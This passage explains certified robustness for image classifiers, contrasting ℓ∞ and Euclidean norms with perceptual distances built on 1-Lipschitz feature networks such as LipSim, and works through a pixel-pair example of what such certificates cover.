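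The same ball can also exclude changes that people hardly notice. Shifting the white line by one pixel moves the image nearly five times as far in Euclidean distance as the ten-pixel alteration does. Increasing the radius to include the shift would also include many images with a different meaning.

The usual reply is that a stated norm makes the claim definite. That is a good reason to state a norm, but it doesn't justify treating a certificate in that norm as evidence of robustness in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concedes that neither the ℓ∞ nor the Euclidean norm models human perception perfectly, but notes that each gives a mathematically explicit perturbation model. Brau and colleagues likewise note that both robustness and certification require defining "small". A claim to resist all changes that people wouldn't notice can't be proved or properly tested until someone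 defines that set. Because the ℓ∞ defences stated their norm and radius, other researchers could test them inside the ball and show how much worse they did outside it.

Perceptual distances are an attempt to keep the definite claim while choosing a better set. Let φ be a network that turns an image into a list of features, and define the distance between two images as

d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

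If a classifier computes its scores from φ(x), and the map from φ(x) to the scores is L-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, then margin/(√2 · L) is a certified radius in d. The proof doesn't require a bound on φ. But if φ is an ordinary network, an invisible change to the pixels can move the features a long way, so the certified ball in d can exclude an image that looks identical to the original.

Making φ itself 1-Lipschitz prevents this. Then d is at most the Euclidean distance, so a ball in d contains the Euclidean ball of the same radius, and usually much more. LipSim, which Sara Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a perceptual distance built on a 1-Lipschitz network.

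For example, let φ replace each pair of adjacent pixels with their sum divided by √2, which is 1-Lipschitz. Swapping a black and a white pixel within a pair is a Euclidean change of 1.41 but has size zero in d, so every certificate in d covers it. This is an advantage if people do not see the swap, but if it visibly changes what the image shows, a classifier that receives only φ(x) cannot label both images correctly. A Lipschitz bound on φ does not reveal this problem, so finding it requires comparing d with people's judgments.
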